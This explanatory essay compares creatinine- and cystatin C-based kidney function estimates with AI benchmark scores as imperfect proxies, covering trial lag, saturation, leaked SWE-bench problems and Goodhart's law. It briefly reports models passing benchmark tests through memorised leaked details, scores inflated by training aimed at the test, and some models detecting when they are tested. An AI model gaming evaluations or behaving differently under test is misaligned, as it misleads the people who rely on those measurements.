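The standard behind the 73% to 80% agreement was loose for this group. A margin of 3 a year allows an error of 9 over three years, twice the fall in median measured GFR, which went from 48.1 to 43.6. Judging from the published quartiles, and assuming that the changes roughly follow a bell curve, an estimate of no change for every patient would have met the standard in about 65% of them.

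Detecting the patients whose kidneys are failing fastest is a harder test, and doctors most need to identify them because they may need earlier treatment or referral. In 139 people, measured GFR fell by at least 25% and they moved into a worse disease category. The 2009 CKD-EPI creatinine equation detected 75 of them, a sensitivity of 54%. No equation did better, and the worst detected 45%. Specificity, the share of the other 736 people correctly classed as not progressing, was above 90% for every equation. But because progression was uncommon, nearly half of the people the 2009 equation classed as progressing had not progressed.

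Adding cystatin C improved agreement on yearly change by several points but did not improve the detection of progression. Someone who saw only the agreement results would wrongly expect the combined equations to be better at identifying patients whose kidney disease was getting worse.

Among the 139, measured GFR fell by a median of 16.4, while the 2009 creatinine equation showed a fall of 12.2, about a quarter less. The equation underestimated the group's GFR at the start, with a median of 43.1 against a measured 47.7, but was nearly exact at the end, with 29.1 against 29.6. An evaluator who checked the equation only at the end of the study would have found almost no bias and missed its error in tracking the decline.

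Scandrett and colleagues offer several explanations for why the equations understated the fall in GFR. In this cohort the equations underestimated GFR above about 40 and overestimated it below about 30 to 40, so a fall from the higher range to the lower one looks smaller than it is. As kidneys fail, the tubules also secrete a larger share of the creatinine, the body removes more of it by other routes, and patients lose muscle and produce less of it. These changes in creatinine cannot be the whole explanation, because the equations based on cystatin C alone also understated the fall.

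Part of the gap probably arises because the researchers identified progression by measured GFR. The 139 will therefore include some people whose first measurement happened to be too high or whose second was too low, which exaggerates the measured fall. The shortfall was smaller in the whole cohort, which was not selected this way. Its median fell by 3.7 on the creatinine equation and 4.5 on iohexol.

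Random error in the reference measure matters more for change than for a single value, because a difference contains the errors of two measurements. Suppose one measured GFR has an error of 8%, or about 4 mL/min at a GFR of 48. The difference between two such measurements has an error of about 5.4 mL/min, or 1.8 mL/min a year over three years. Even a perfect estimate would then fail the study's standard in roughly one patient in ten. The researchers found signs that this error had lowered agreement. When they modelled measured change with the extra iohexol tests that some participants had at one and two years, agreement for the 2009 creatinine equation rose by 7.4 points. Adding only more eGFR readings made little difference.

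Findings from other studies differ on how much eGFR understates decline. Scandrett and colleagues cite a retrospective study of 3,532 patients in which the 2009 equation had large errors in only 15%. They also cite a study of 71 people with polycystic kidney disease in which the equations missed more than half of a one-year fall in GFR. A trial that uses GFR slope as an endpoint can average out random errors across its patients, but this does not correct for an equation that systematically understates decline.

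### The slow reference measure in AI

AI benchmark scores don't lag the way creatinine does, because a developer can run a benchmark as soon as a model is ready, and the score depends only on that model and the test conditions. The reference measure usually lags instead, because careful studies of how people perform with AI take months and models change in the meantime.

The Center for Global Development notes that a randomised trial can take two years or longer from planning to final results, by which time the model it tested may no longer be available. Shorter trials have the same problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a laboratory trial during which four new frontier models appeared. The METR account proposes running in-depth trials about every six months to validate the benchmarks that developers use in between.

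For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. One interviewee said that when reviewers ask for results on another model, researchers have to recruit new participants. Another said that the same group would perform differently six months later because people become more used to the tools. The model can also change during a study. A cybersecurity researcher found that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer accessible. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, about nine months before the current version of the paper, which is dated May 2026.

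Progress in AI can also make the reference measure less reliable. METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In August 2025 it began a second trial, which again randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The trial was therefore losing the developers and tasks that AI probably helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed to these losses. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much the benefit had grown.

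One solution is to give all participants AI and compare models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot directly measured the change between two models, but only on a single task. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2 when the results appeared on 30 November 2026.

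A doctor can partly correct a lagging creatinine reading because the equation for the lag is known. Evaluators have no such equation for the time between a trial and the newest model. They can use the rise in benchmark scores to project the trial's result forward, but this assumes that the scores track real change, which the trial was supposed to test.

Benchmark scores may not even show how fast models are improving. A loss of 10 mL/min is the same volume of kidney filtration at any starting level, but a ten-point gain on a benchmark can represent different amounts of improvement depending on the starting score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's central estimate as roughly twice the previous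 pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Readers cannot easily check these choices because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Benchmark ceilings

A benchmark also becomes less sensitive to change as scores approach the maximum. Suppose a new version of a model makes half as many errors as the old one on a test of 500 questions. If the score rises from 80% to 90%, the gain is more than four standard errors, but if it rises from 98% to 99%, chance could easily explain the difference. Creatinine is similarly insensitive to change in people with good kidney function.

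Repeated runs also add some noise. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes rerunning small language models on 6,596 versions of school mathematics questions, with identical settings that should have removed deliberate randomness. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed. About as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so average accuracy stayed steady, but the changes would matter to someone studying which questions a new model version had learned to answer.

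Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its leading models score near the observed ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish reliably. To measure this, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get a ratio R, and calculate:

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the models tie and approaches 0 as they separate. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

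The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. Because test sizes vary enormously, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a test of 1,000 questions on which the first model scores 96% and the fifth 94%, their method gives an index of about 0.87, which is high saturation, while the ordinary standard error gives about 0.015, which is low. When they applied the ordinary standard error to all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated also follows partly from the formula, since more questions reduce the standard error. The index is more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

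Saturation is not a defect if the models have mastered the task and the user only wanted to know whether they had. It is a problem for anyone tracking further progress, and the usual response is a harder test. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring above 90% on a popular older benchmark. Switching to a new test makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones, as switching to a new creatinine assay does. The Norwegian kidney researchers made their results comparable again by reanalysing frozen blood. Evaluators can do the same by running old models on the new test, if those models are still available.

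Another response is to keep easy questions and score them more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

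Some of this drop is arithmetic. If errors occur at random, a model that is right 98% of the time gets four answers in a row right 92% of the time, and one that is right 96% of the time does so 85% of the time, so a two-point difference becomes a seven-point one. Chance differences widen too, so the wider spread does not by itself make the test more precise. With 136 families, a score of 86% has a standard error of about three points, which leaves the order of closely matched models uncertain. The stricter score still matters to users, since an automated process may need the right answer every time.

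The test by Kelly and colleagues cannot show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because they kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from early to mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter prevented the test from being saturated from the start, but it also selected questions that were difficult for those particular models. Comparing one of the five with its successor will therefore tend to exaggerate the improvement, just as selecting patients by a large fall in measured GFR exaggerates their decline.

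## What moves a proxy besides the thing it measures

A creatinine reading depends on filtration and on several other things. The steady-state relation shows where each one enters:

creatinine = (output of muscle + intake from food) / (GFR + tubular secretion + removal by the gut)

The denominator adds three clearances in mL/min, but the doctor wants to know only the first. An estimate can still be good if the other terms are small, and an equation can adjust for them if they are large but known. If they are unknown but stable, they distort a single reading but largely cancel when a doctor compares two readings from the same patient. A benchmark score likewise reflects a model's ability, but also whether the model has seen the questions, how the test marks answers and what the developer trained the model to do.

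### Muscle, meat and medicines

*The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function* (Ávila, Mora Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which men excreted 33% more creatinine a day than women, even after adjusting for weight. The equations allow for this average difference in muscle but not for a patient who has unusually little muscle. Lahens and colleagues estimate that cirrhosis, which often wastes muscle, raises the 2021 CKD-EPI creatinine estimate by 19% relative to measured GFR, and that being underweight raises it by 13%. Such biases accumulate, and Lahens and colleagues put the overestimate for a young, underweight woman with a kidney transplant at 23% to 30%, depending on the equation.

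Eating cooked meat can change the reading within hours because cooking converts some of the creatine in meat into creatinine. Ávila and colleagues describe an experiment by Preiss and colleagues with 32 volunteers and outpatients. Within two hours of a meal with cooked meat, their median eGFR fell from 84 to 59.5, just below the threshold for chronic kidney disease. A meal without meat had little effect.

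Creatine supplements, which athletes take to build strength, have a similar effect. *Impact of creatine supplementation on kidney health* (Almeida, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 randomised trials and found that creatine raised blood creatinine by 0.14 mg/dL. GFR calculated from creatinine fell by 10.75 mL/min compared with placebo. In trials that measured GFR with an injected marker, it was 5.89 mL/min higher with creatine, a difference that chance could explain.

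Some drugs raise creatinine by blocking its secretion in the tubules. Early studies cited by Ávila and colleagues attribute 10% to 40% of the creatinine in healthy people's urine to secretion, and *Issues of Acute Kidney Injury Staging and Management in Sepsis* gives a share of up to 50% in chronic kidney disease. Suppose a patient's kidneys filter 50 mL/min and the tubules clear another 10. A drug that blocks secretion completely reduces total clearance from 60 to 50, so creatinine settles 20% higher although filtration is unchanged. Ávila and colleagues give these figures for three such drugs:

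| Drug | Used for | Rise in creatinine | Measured GFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cimetidine | Excess stomach acid | About 15% | No change (inulin) |
| Trimethoprim | Bacterial infection | 15–30% | No change (iothalamate) |
| Abemaciclib | Breast cancer | 10–40% | No change (iohexol) |

A doctor who doesn't know about this effect might mistake the rise for kidney damage and stop a drug the patient needs. The rise usually comes quickly, levels off and stays within 0.4 to 0.5 mg/dL, which can help distinguish it from kidney damage. The dose probably matters too. In the Paris patients, cotrimoxazole, which contains trimethoprim, lowered creatinine estimates by only about 7%, and most of those taking it were on low preventive doses.

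Doctors can use this effect by giving a patient cimetidine before a urine collection. Creatinine clearance then comes close to GFR measured with iohexol, because little secretion remains to inflate it. But researchers have probably not found every influence on creatinine. Lahens and colleagues found that loop diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, raised creatinine estimates by 8% to 10%. They believe nobody had described this before, and they could not tell whether muscle or secretion was responsible.

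### A second marker with different errors

Laboratories can also measure cystatin C, a small protein that all cells with a nucleus produce. The glomeruli filter it and the tubules break it down. Its blood level depends much less on muscle and meat than creatinine's does. But Visinescu, Rusu and colleagues (2024), in *Cystatin C*, list inflammation, smoking, obesity, thyroid disease and steroid treatment among the things that raise it. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* adds that some tumours produce it.

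Two imperfect markers can be better than one if their errors differ. When two estimates have errors of the same size, and those errors have a correlation of r, the error of their average is:

error of the average = error of one × √((1 + r) / 2)

If two estimates each have an error of 20%, their average has an error of 14% when the errors are independent and 17% when they correlate at 0.5. If the errors are identical, averaging does not reduce them.

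*Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (Lamb, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) compared the equations in 1,167 people from the English cohort that Scandrett and colleagues followed for three years. The CKD-EPI estimates were within 30% of measured GFR for 88.0% of people with creatinine, 89.5% with cystatin C and 94.9% with both. The standard deviations of the errors were 9.3, 9.1 and 7.6 mL/min/1.73 m². If the combined equation works roughly like an average, these standard deviations imply that the creatinine and cystatin C errors correlate at about 0.36. Some of that correlation comes from the reference measure, because an error in a patient's iohexol result affects both comparisons. An 8% error in measured GFR would account for nearly half of the shared error.

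The second marker, cystatin C, also needs a reliable assay. The first assay Lamb and colleagues used read too high, and P30 for the cystatin C equation was only 72.5% until they recalibrated the results against another manufacturer's test.

The accuracy gained by adding cystatin C to creatinine varies between groups. For older adults, *Estimated GFR Accuracy When Cystatin C– and Creatinine-Based Estimates Are Discrepant* gives a P30 (the share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR) of 79% for creatinine, 86% for cystatin C and 91% for the two combined. In *Measuring or estimating glomerular filtration rate in potential kidney donors*, the combined equations were about as precise as those using creatinine alone, and their P30 ranged from 78.5% to 93.5%. *Should Cystatin C eGFR Become Routine Clinical Practice?* describes a meta-analysis in which the accuracy of the combined CKD-EPI equation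 was 7.5% ahead of creatinine alone and 3.2% ahead of cystatin C alone.

Results from Paris show why the gain depends on the patient. Lahens and colleagues estimated how much each condition or drug shifts the CKD-EPI estimates, with the other factors held constant:

| Condition or drug | Creatinine | Cystatin C | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | +19% | −8% | +2% |
| Underweight | +13% | +5% | +8% |
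| HIV infection | −5% | −7% | −6% |
| Corticosteroids | +2% | −8% | −4% |
| Cotrimoxazole | −7% | 0% | −3% |

In cirrhosis, the creatinine and cystatin C estimates err in opposite directions, so combining them nearly cancels the errors. In HIV infection, both estimates are too low, so combining them does not help. For someone taking cotrimoxazole, cystatin C alone is less biased than the combination, because the combination includes the distorted creatinine estimate.

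A large difference between the two estimates can also warn a doctor that something is wrong. Grubb, Nyman and Björk (2011), in *Improved estimation of glomerular filtration rate (GFR)*, averaged the estimates for 857 Swedish patients. Where the two differed by 40% or more, the P30 of the average was 79.6%, compared with 90% or more in every group with a smaller difference. In 18.3% of the patients with these large differences, the average was wrong by more than 30% but at least one of the separate estimates was not. A doctor who knew which marker to trust could therefore have done much better than the average, while a doctor who didn't know had good reason to measure GFR directly.

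Close agreement between the two estimates was less informative. When they were within 10% of each other, P30 was 90.0%, no better than the 94.3% for differences of 20% to 29%. Two markers can agree because both are right or because something has shifted both in the same direction.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI coding, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and the change must pass automated tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI published this version in 2024 but later stopped reporting scores on it, and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

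OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. Because OpenAI selected problems that o3 had trouble with, the review was well suited to finding tests that reject correct answers, but it gives little indication of how many other problems have tests that accept wrong ones.

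The problems and their solutions are also public, so models can encounter them in training, which researchers call contamination. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This shows that they had seen those problems, but not how much that raised their scores.

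Leaks and faulty tests can also reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about when that parameter was introduced. An equally able model without this knowledge would probably have failed.

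OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human check classed 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, human engineers put the figure at 34.1%, and OpenAI settled on about 30%. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

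The best score on these tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70% on those alone, so at least ten points of the best score must come from broken tasks. The model may have passed lenient tests with incomplete work, or guessed or remembered what the strict tests required. Because strict tests lower scores while lenient ones raise them, the total can look plausible even when both kinds of error are large.

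The answer format also affects the score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 62.5%. Evaluators can correct for guessing because they know the number of options, much as a creatinine equation corrects for age. They can rarely correct for leaked questions this way, because they do not know what the model saw in training or how much it helped.

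### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Choosing the model with the highest score inflates the score somewhat. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally able versions of a model, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be 3.7 points above that version's true level. Training aimed at the test can inflate the score more, because practice on thousands of similar problems may raise the score more than it raises ability at other work.

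Contamination can be accidental, since developers collect enormous quantities of text and code from the internet, and benchmark answers may be among them. New or private questions largely solve that problem. They do less against deliberate optimisation, because a developer who knows the style of a test can train for it without seeing the questions. Such training isn't necessarily cheating, as practice on coding problems may make a model better at coding in general. One way to check for general improvement is to compare the gain on the targeted test with the gain on an unfamiliar test of the same ability.

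Deliberate optimisation of a proxy has only weak parallels in kidney care. Cooked meat and trimethoprim raise creatinine regardless of anyone's intentions, and their effects are steady enough to measure and publish. A would-be kidney donor could skip meat before the blood test, but that would make the estimate more accurate. The closest parallel is a company that selects drugs for their effect on eGFR, and so may favour one that raises the estimate without protecting the kidneys. Even then, the kidneys do not adapt to the test, whereas AI developers train new models every few months with published scores in mind, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

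### Combining many benchmarks

People who distrust any single benchmark often average several. The formula for two estimates extends to n of them:

error of the average = error of one × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

For measures that each have an error of 20%, the average has these errors:

| Number of measures | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 17% | 19% |
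| 5 | 9% | 15% | 18% |
| 10 | 6% | 15% | 18% |
| No limit | 0% | 14% | 18% |

If the errors of different benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, combining any number of them is no better than combining two with independent errors. Public coding tests that use similar sources and mark answers the same way may well have correlated errors, but nobody can calculate the correlation without a reference measure of coding ability.

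The research group Epoch AI has developed a more elaborate way to combine benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

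A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would score 23% and 88%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests, and it can track progress after scores on individual benchmarks reach their ceilings.

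Combining benchmarks seems to help. Ho and colleagues compared the scale with METR's time horizons, which rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were less accurate than assuming the same value for every model. But time horizons are themselves test results, so the comparison shows only that the scale agrees with another test, not how well it predicts useful work.

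The method cannot remove an error that all the benchmarks share. If leaked questions raise one model's scores on every benchmark by as much as an extra 0.2 of capability would, the formula fits those scores equally well with a C that is 0.2 too high. That error would matter, because the top ten models were within about 0.2 of each other and the best models were improving by about 0.55 a year. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their scale inherits the faults of its benchmarks and depends on the prompts, tools and computing power that testers used. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding new evidence. The set-up for a benchmark can also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes a significant upgrade in February 2026 to the software that Epoch uses to run models on it.

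Kidney researchers could show that adding cystatin C to creatinine improved their estimates because they could check them against measured GFR. They also had a biological reason to expect the two markers to have different errors, since muscle affects creatinine much more than cystatin C. The closest equivalent in AI would be to combine a public, automatically marked test with private tasks that experts write and grade. Leaks and faulty automated tests would affect only the public test, although the experts would make errors of their own.

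Disagreement between benchmarks can be a warning, as it is between creatinine and cystatin C. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two developers concentrate on different skills. Leaked problems could also explain the high coding scores, and distinguishing the two explanations would require new problems that none of the models had seen.

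## Carrying a calibration to a new population

Researchers fit a GFR equation to several thousand people, and doctors then use it on millions of others. This is transport, the use of a calibration on a population, model or period other than the one that supplied the data. The equation works in the new group if people with the same creatinine, age and sex have the same average GFR in both groups. In the United States, the longest dispute over whether this is true was about race.

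### The race term

Black participants in the MDRD Study had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle. An equation that ignored the difference would have underestimated Black participants' GFR, so the standard version of the MDRD equation multiplies the estimate for Black patients by 1.212. The CKD-EPI group found a smaller difference in its own data and set the multiplier at 1.159 in 2009.

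The early data were limited. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* (Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues, 2022), 88% of the MDRD patients were White, and staff originally recorded ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by skin colour. In 2021 the investigators changed this account and stated that participants had identified themselves. The CKD-EPI group had more data on Black participants, who numbered 2,601 and made up nearly a third of its sample.

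The 2009 equation has the same form as the 2021 one, with slightly different coefficients. For the man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, the same blood sample can give three results:

| Rule | Calculation | eGFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, patient not recorded as Black | 141 × 1.667^−1.209 × 0.993^60 | 50 |
| 2009 equation, patient recorded as Black | The same × 1.159 | 58 |
| 2021 equation, all patients | 142 × 1.667^−1.200 × 0.9938^60 | 53 |

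Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a yes-or-no term cannot describe people of mixed descent. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues give the example of a 45-year-old man with a Black mother, a White father and a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL. The 2009 equation estimates his kidney function at 35 if the clinic records him as Black and just under 30 if it does not. US doctors refer patients below 30 to a kidney specialist. Black Americans already develop kidney failure at about three times the rate of White Americans, and a term that raised their estimates could delay diagnosis, referral and transplants.

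Some hospitals dropped the multiplier and kept the rest of the equation. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which spent about ten months comparing the alternatives on accuracy against measured GFR, availability of tests, and consequences for patients. In September 2021 it recommended that all US laboratories switch immediately to the 2021 creatinine equation. It also endorsed equations that add cystatin C, judging them more accurate.

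### The trade-off between groups

The CKD-EPI group compared the options in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose data it had not used for fitting. The errors below are medians of estimated minus measured GFR, in mL/min/1.73 m².

| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, others | P30, Black participants | P30, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
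| 2009 creatinine, multiplier dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021 creatinine | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C alone | +0.1 | −0.7 | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Dropping the multiplier left estimates for Black participants 7.1 too low. Refitting the equation halved that error but made estimates for everyone else too high by about as much as the remaining error. The gap between the groups' errors was about 7.6 in both cases. A single curve fitted to both groups has to pass between them, and its position depends on how many people each group contributes. When the researchers varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%, the error in each group changed but the gap did not.

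The multiplier also introduced bias, leaving estimates 3.2 higher, relative to measured GFR, for Black participants than for others. Interpolating between the two gaps suggests that a multiplier of about 1.11 would have eliminated the difference between groups in these data.

Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found a similar figure in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*. Among 1,248 participants in a US study of chronic kidney disease, measured GFR was 12.8% higher in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex. When the researchers fitted a creatinine equation without race to two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the rest, it underestimated GFR in Black participants by a median of 4.0. Only 31% of the estimates for Black participants were within 10% of measured GFR, compared with 42% when the equation included race. P30, the usual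 measure of accuracy, did not reveal this difference because it was 86% for both equations.

Hsu and colleagues also tested the explanation based on muscle. Adjusting for body composition and for the creatinine in a day's urine reduced the difference only from 12.8% to 8.7%. They found no difference in tubular secretion, so most of the 12.8% difference remains unexplained. A genetic measure of African ancestry could replace recorded race in the equation with similar accuracy.

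The two research teams agreed on most of the facts but made different recommendations. Hsu and colleagues opposed removing race from creatinine equations, because doing so adds a systematic error for Black patients, and proposed measuring cystatin C instead. Their cystatin C equation, which has no race term, had a median error of about 0.3 in both racial groups. The CKD-EPI team considered its new creatinine equation accurate enough for many purposes and possibly fairer than dropping the multiplier, since the new equation averages the difference across everyone. The team also wanted wider use of cystatin C. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) supports the case for cystatin C. In its pooled analysis, equations using cystatin C alone had average errors of 0.5 or less in both racial groups, while the errors of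 creatinine equations in Black participants ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low.

For Black patients, the old creatinine equation was about as far above measured GFR as the new one is below it. Which error does more harm depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low may lead a doctor to stop metformin, a diabetes drug, or to give too small a dose of another medicine. One that is too high may delay a transplant. US patients who are not yet on dialysis start accruing waiting time for a kidney when their GFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose 2009 estimate would have been 20 without the multiplier got 23.2 with it. If that higher estimate was falling by 2 a year, he qualified about 19 months later than he would have without the multiplier.

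The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules, prohibited race-inclusive calculations in June 2022. According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the ban did not help candidates already on the list, so a second policy took effect in January 2023. *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), describes how every transplant programme had to find the Black candidates whose starting date depended on a race-inclusive estimate, check whether a race-neutral one would have qualified them sooner, and apply to have the date corrected. UNOS reports a median waiting-time credit of 1.7 years, and the American Kidney Fund, a patient charity, reports that more than 21,000 people received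 a credit.

HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes a study in which Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues linked higher transplant rates among Black patients to a policy that gave them back waiting time. The American Kidney Fund puts the increase at about five transplants per 1,000 listings. The study was not randomised, and the gain may not last, because ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports declining transplant rates despite the credited time.

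### Results from other countries

The multiplier described a difference among Americans, and researchers elsewhere have found a smaller one or none. Rocha, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required*, measured GFR in 100 Brazilian patients, 61 of whom they classed as African Brazilian by appearance. Measured GFR averaged 49.8 in these 61, while the 2009 equation gave an average of 50.4 without the multiplier and 58.4 with it. The multiplier lowered P30 from 75.4% to 67.2%, a difference of only five people, but the shift in the average was too large to explain by chance.

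Rocha and colleagues also review earlier studies from Europe and Africa. African Europeans had creatinine 8% higher than White Europeans matched for GFR, age, sex and body size, so the US multiplier overcorrected. Among 494 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ivory Coast, both the MDRD and CKD-EPI equations performed better without the multiplier.

An equation that omits race can still be badly wrong in a new population. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* (Yadav, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) tested ten equations in northern India on 187 potential kidney donors and 225 people with chronic kidney disease.

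| Equation | Average error | P30 |
|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009, creatinine | +17.0 | 43% |
| CKD-EPI 2021, creatinine | +19.2 | 41% |
| EKFC, creatinine | +15.0 | 47% |
| CKD-EPI, cystatin C | −3.7 | 61% |
| EKFC, cystatin C | +0.2 | 60% |

Low creatinine production probably explains much of the overestimate. The Indian participants ate little meat and excreted a median of 865 mg of creatinine a day, compared with 1,289 mg in the American patients whom Hsu and colleagues studied. The overestimate matters for potential donors because they would give up half their kidney tissue. The 2009 equation put every donor candidate's GFR above 60, but about one in five had a measured GFR below 60.

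Cystatin C removed most of the average error, but about 40% of estimates were still wrong by more than 30%. The EKFC cystatin C equation had a tiny average error because two larger errors nearly cancelled. Its mean estimate was 3.7 too low for potential donors and 3.5 too high for patients with kidney disease.

The 2021 equation offers less benefit in Europe, where most patients are not Black. Visinescu and colleagues note that the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation, without the multiplier. The results from Paris also slightly favoured the 2009 version.

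Huisman, Vosters and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, examined how much the choice of equation matters, using data on 21,617 residents of Amsterdam. When they replaced the 2009 equation and its multiplier with the 2021 one, average eGFR among Ghanaian participants fell from 104 to 93, and the share below 60 rose from 1.4% to 2.9%. But the two equations agreed on whether a person had chronic kidney disease for about 99% or more of participants in every group. Participants averaged 44 years old, and most of the diagnoses depended on albumin in the urine, which no GFR equation affects. Because nobody measured GFR, the study shows how many people would change category but cannot show which equation was right.

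### Four ways to adapt an equation

A health system whose patients differ from the people whose data produced an equation can refit it by estimating every coefficient again from local patients with measured GFR. This can correct errors that vary with age or creatinine level, but it requires many expensive measurements. The 2021 equation was a refit only in a limited sense, because it reused the 2009 data and so contained no new information about India.

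Adding a local coefficient takes less work because researchers have to estimate only one number. In the Indian study, measured GFR averaged 74% of the 2021 estimate, so multiplying every estimate by 0.74 would remove most of the average error. It would leave most of the scatter, and a factor from one hospital in Chandigarh might not suit people elsewhere in India who eat a different diet. The US race term was a coefficient of this kind, and doctors in other countries applied it to people who shared only a racial label with the Americans it was estimated from.

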